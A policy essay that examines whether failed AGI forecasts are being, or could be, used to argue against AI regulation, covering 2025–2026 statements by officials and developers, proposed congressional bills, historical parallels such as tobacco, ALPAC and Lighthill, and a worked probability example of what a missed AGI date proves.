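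The states did not all turn against regulation after GPT-5's launch. Colorado's House voted that August to delay the state's AI law by four months, but in response to developers' objections. In September, California's governor signed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. If disappointment with GPT-5 had persuaded lawmakers that such risks were imaginary, SB 53 should have been one of the first bills to be weakened or rejected.

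### Who makes the argument

Critics sometimes describe a strategy in which a developer forecasts AGI for 2027 to raise money, then, after 2027 passes without AGI, tells Congress that the fears were exaggerated and no law is needed. This is a strategy only if the same developer does both, or at least works with whoever makes the argument to Congress.

The table sorts the best-documented remarks by who made them.

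| Speaker | Role | Remark | Did it rest on a failed AI forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, August 2025 | Forecasting developer | "AGI" is not a useful term | No |
| Clark of Anthropic, August 2025 | Forecasting developer | Powerful AI is still on track for the end of 2026 | No |
| Amodei, August 2026 | Forecasting developer | AI companies haven't delivered on their "big promises" | No, he meant benefits to the world, and he was defending regulation |
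| Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, August 2025 | Other company | AI will not be smarter than people | No |
| Gavin Baker, August 2026 | Investor | Amodei's warnings have fuelled a backlash against data centres | No |
| Burry, September 2026 | Investor | Language models will never become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down | No, on the limits of the technology |
| Sacks, August 2025 | Official and former investor | "Doomer narratives were wrong" | Yes, but he named no law |
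| Krishnan, August 2025 | Official | Imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" | Yes |

The two people who used the forecasts' failure as an argument were officials who had not made the forecasts. Sacks has a background in venture capital, and his firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he joined the White House (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). But he is unlikely to be working with Anthropic to use failed forecasts against regulation, since he has accused the company of scaring people to capture its regulators.

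Altman's record comes closest to the first half of a two-step strategy. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying that the term wasn't useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). Dropping the term is convenient for someone whose forecast may fail, because nobody can then say exactly what he failed to build. But Altman doesn't seem to have used the change to argue for weaker rules. When OpenAI asked California for lighter treatment that month, it based the request on commitments it had already made elsewhere.

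Three weeks after GPT-5's release, Clark repeated that the kind of powerful AI Amodei had described would be "buildable" by the end of 2026, though he added that there were many reasons it might not happen. A developer who meant to benefit from a failed forecast would have had little reason to renew it just as officials were saying it had failed.

A better candidate for the strategy is Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws. Transformer reported that its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. If the fund ran advertisements arguing that laws were unnecessary because AGI had failed to arrive, Brockman, who forecasts AGI, would be helping to fund an argument that his own forecast was wrong. A critic could check this by reading the advertisements.

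Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, thinks developers don't need to use failed forecasts against regulation or a shutdown. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (2025), he argues that by the time a forecast fails, governments and investors will already have moved money from clean energy and education into AI, and made other changes that are hard to reverse. He doesn't measure how much of this the forecasts caused. But if he is right, a developer would gain most while people still believed the forecast, and would have good reason not to remind them of it afterwards.

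### The case against the 2026 bills

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down, members of Congress proposed much stronger measures than in 2025. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require AI companies to have a "kill switch" for models that go wrong. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

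If failed forecasts were an important weapon against regulation, this would have been a natural time to use them. The opponents mostly used other arguments:

- Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, saying it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day. Senate leader John Thune saw no urgency and accused Democrats of politicising the issue, according to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026).
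- House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.
- Sacks called the fears "a panic" that politicians were amplifying before an election, and said that China would race ahead if America paused (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Reason's objection to the Sanders–Casar bill depends on AI having progressed quickly. The bill would outlaw any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors said today's models can do this, so Reason argues that the bill would make it a crime to build or run systems already in use.

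Trump used arguments that are hard to reconcile. On 14 September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Eight days later he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seems to have used the word as a grander name for AI. Either way, he was promising rapid progress, which nobody would do if they wanted to argue that AGI has failed to arrive.

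Sacks opposed heavy regulation in both 2025 and 2026, but he gave different reasons. In 2025 he said that AI wasn't taking off. In 2026, when Amodei and others said that AI was starting to speed up its own development, he said that a pause would help China. The change suggests that the failed take-off was never his main reason.

Opponents may also have ignored failed forecasts because there were few of them. By 2026, Musk's date for AGI had passed, but those of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had not. Arguments from failed forecasts could become much more common in 2028 if AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, or in February 2029 if Altman's forecast fails too. By then Congress may also have voted on the bills. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), and Casar wants the new Congress to pass a narrower ban on AI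 that improves itself.

### Doubt as a political tool

People with something to lose from regulation have often promoted doubt about a danger. In the 1950s tobacco companies encouraged doubt about whether smoking caused cancer, and fossil fuel companies later did much the same with climate change. They only had to persuade officials that scientists hadn't settled the matter, not prove that their products were safe. In 2018 Seth Baum asked whether the same might happen with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He calls scepticism politicised when the speaker has a goal other than understanding the subject better.

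The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* summarises Baum's finding that doubt about superintelligence had some political use, but far less than doubt about climate change. Some AI researchers seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding. Baum found only hints of technology companies using such doubt politically. He also acknowledged that the sceptics might be right, since a person can hold a correct view for a political reason.

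Baum expected the tactic to work well if companies took it up. Doctors who studied lung cancer didn't work for cigarette makers, but many of the people best able to judge AI also build it. The uncertainty is also harder to resolve. Researchers could count deaths among smokers, and climate scientists can start from well-understood physics, but nobody can observe a superintelligence before it exists. This makes it easier to spread doubt dishonestly, though it also gives people better reason to be doubtful.

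The comparison with tobacco companies fits the leading AI developers poorly. According to AlgorithmWatch, American cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of smoking's harms by calling for more research. Altman and Amodei, by contrast, have told the public that their products could be catastrophic.

The theories of politicised doubt and strategic hype also predict opposite lies. Baum notes that ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed climate change while the company's publicity questioned it. The equivalent for AI would be a company whose researchers privately expect AGI in 2028 while its lobbyists say it is decades away. Critics of strategic hype accuse developers of privately expecting AGI later than they say. A developer could tell one lie to investors and the other to Congress, but it would have to keep each audience from hearing what it told the other,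 which would be hard because most of what executives say about AGI is public.

### Crying wolf

People who dismiss warnings about AI often say that earlier generations feared new technology too. The investor Sarah Guo has said that everything "from trains to electricity" was once considered the end of the world. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* opens with the Mayan calendar's supposed apocalypse of 2012 and a climate forecast that Greta Thunberg seemed to make for 2023. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) cites fears of overpopulation and running out of resources.

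Defenders of the warnings reply that most of these cases are not very similar. Victorians worried that trains might drive passengers mad, a much smaller harm than human extinction. In 2008, when some people feared that a new particle collider in Switzerland would create a black hole, physicists checked and explained why it was safe. Many leading AI researchers, by contrast, share the public's fear. Warnings of computer failures on 1 January 2000 helped prompt programmers to spend years repairing software, which prevented most of the failures.

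Mowshowitz draws an analogy to an imagined person who heard in 1906 that the risk of a great war was rising, and announced in 1911 that the danger had passed because no war had come. Another heard about Covid early, knew nobody who had it by February 2020, and called it a false alarm. These examples show that a warning isn't refuted just because nothing has happened yet, but Mowshowitz picked two warnings that came true, just as R Street picked ones that didn't. Palladium's essay concedes that people should judge each prediction of doom on its own reasoning, separately from the general pattern.

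A narrower complaint is that people who worry about AI have raised false alarms. Kevin Roose of the New York Times has spoken of a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing new systems that don't end the world. Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the doomers' predictions wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and he fears that people will have stopped listening by the time AGI arrives.

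Some of these supposed failures gave no specific date. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can call that range wrong until 2043. People also confuse a request for regulation with a prediction of disaster, but someone can want regulation as a precaution without expecting a disaster to happen.

Campaigners have sometimes asked for strict rules too early. In 2023 the nonprofit The Future Society proposed strict requirements for models trained with as little as 10²³ operations, although companies had already released larger models without catastrophe. The Sanders–Casar pause would start at 10²⁵, a hundred times higher. If regulators set a threshold too low and nothing bad happens, opponents can fairly cite that against the next proposed threshold.

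Many sceptics of AI doom still want regulation. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* cites past panics about technology and doubts that AI will end humanity, but says the dangers should prompt "anxiety and regulation—not bunkers". It presents hackers and bioweapons as greater concerns. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* likewise rejects talk of an AI apocalypse but says governments must deal with real risks. A failed AGI forecast would not give these sceptics a reason to oppose regulation, because their support never depended on the forecast.

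### What a missed date proves

A missed date should change a reasonable person's mind somewhat, by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a lawmaker considers two theories equally likely. Under the short theory, AGI is certain to arrive from 2026 to 2030, with an equal chance in each of those five years. Under the long theory, it is equally likely to arrive in each of the twenty-five years from 2026 to 2050. Then 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI.

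The short theory gave a 3 in 5 chance of two years without AGI, or 0.6. The long theory gave 23 in 25, or 0.92. The probability of the short theory is now

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.92) ≈ 0.39

It has fallen from 50 percent to 39 percent. The missed years are evidence against the short theory, but far from enough to refute it. The table continues the example and adds the chance that AGI arrives in the coming year.

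| At the start of | Probability of the short theory | Chance of AGI in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 12% |
| 2028 | 39% | 16% |
| 2030 | 19% | 23% |
| 2031 | 0% | 5% |

The chance of AGI in the coming year rises even as the theory that AGI will arrive soon becomes less likely, because that theory has fewer years left in which to come true. A lawmaker who supported a safety bill in 2026 and dropped it in 2028 because AGI hadn't arrived would be doing so when AGI was more likely to arrive within a year than it had been in 2026.

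This rise depends on assuming that the short theory has a firm deadline. If the theories instead gave AGI constant yearly chances of 20 percent and 4 percent, the chance for the coming year would fall from 12 percent to about 11 percent after two years without AGI. So a missed date can make AGI in the next year slightly more or less likely, depending on why people expected it early.

A real lawmaker would also know how much AI had progressed, which is usually better evidence than the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. GPT-5 disappointed its users, but Transformer pointed out that its score on METR's measure of task length was in line with the existing trend. Anyone who had based a forecast on that trend had little reason to revise the forecast.

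A late date is also weak evidence about how dangerous AGI will be. If AGI would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in 2029, it would have the same chance in 2045 unless people used the extra sixteen years to make it safer. A government that did nothing because of the delay would waste much of that time. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks people should do much the same things now whether the median forecast for AGI is six years away or fifteen. He thinks a big change in the chance of very fast progress, such as AI taking over all AI research within three years, would matter more.

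Opponents of regulation have a stronger case when a measure is worthwhile only if AGI is close. Suppose a pause costs the economy $8 billion a year and would prevent $100 billion of damage if AGI were otherwise about to arrive that year. Based on the figures in the table, the pause's expected benefit is $12 billion in 2026 and $16 billion in 2028, which is more than it costs. In 2031 the expected benefit is only $5 billion, and an opponent who cites the failed forecast would be right to call for an end to the pause. The failed forecast would not justify ending safety audits that cost $1 billion a year and prevent just as much damage.

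### When missed promises cost AI researchers their money

AI researchers have broken promises before, and governments responded by cutting their funding. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating some sixty Russian sentences into English, and a leader of the project suggested that machine translation might be solved within a few years. It was still unsolved in 1966, when ALPAC, a committee of scientists advising the American agencies that paid for the work, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The agencies then withdrew most of their support.

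Similarly, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council in 1973 that no part of AI had produced the major effect its researchers had promised. The Council sharply cut AI funding, and only a few British universities kept substantial AI programmes. According to Baum, these disappointments later led some AI researchers to dislike talk about superintelligence, because they feared that more big promises would lead to more cuts.

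These cases show that a developer that planned to exploit its own failed forecast would be taking a large risk. A failure that reassured Congress could also alarm investors, who might leave before the company gained anything from lighter rules. The cases don't show how a missed date would affect regulation, since neither country had AI laws to repeal.

Some developers today would face more risk than others. The governments that ALPAC and Lighthill advised could end most of the work by withholding grants, whereas Anthropic has very large sales. Its customers would probably keep paying for a useful programming tool even if AGI did not arrive in 2027. OpenAI depends more on investors' hopes, so it would be at greater risk if they stopped believing in AGI.
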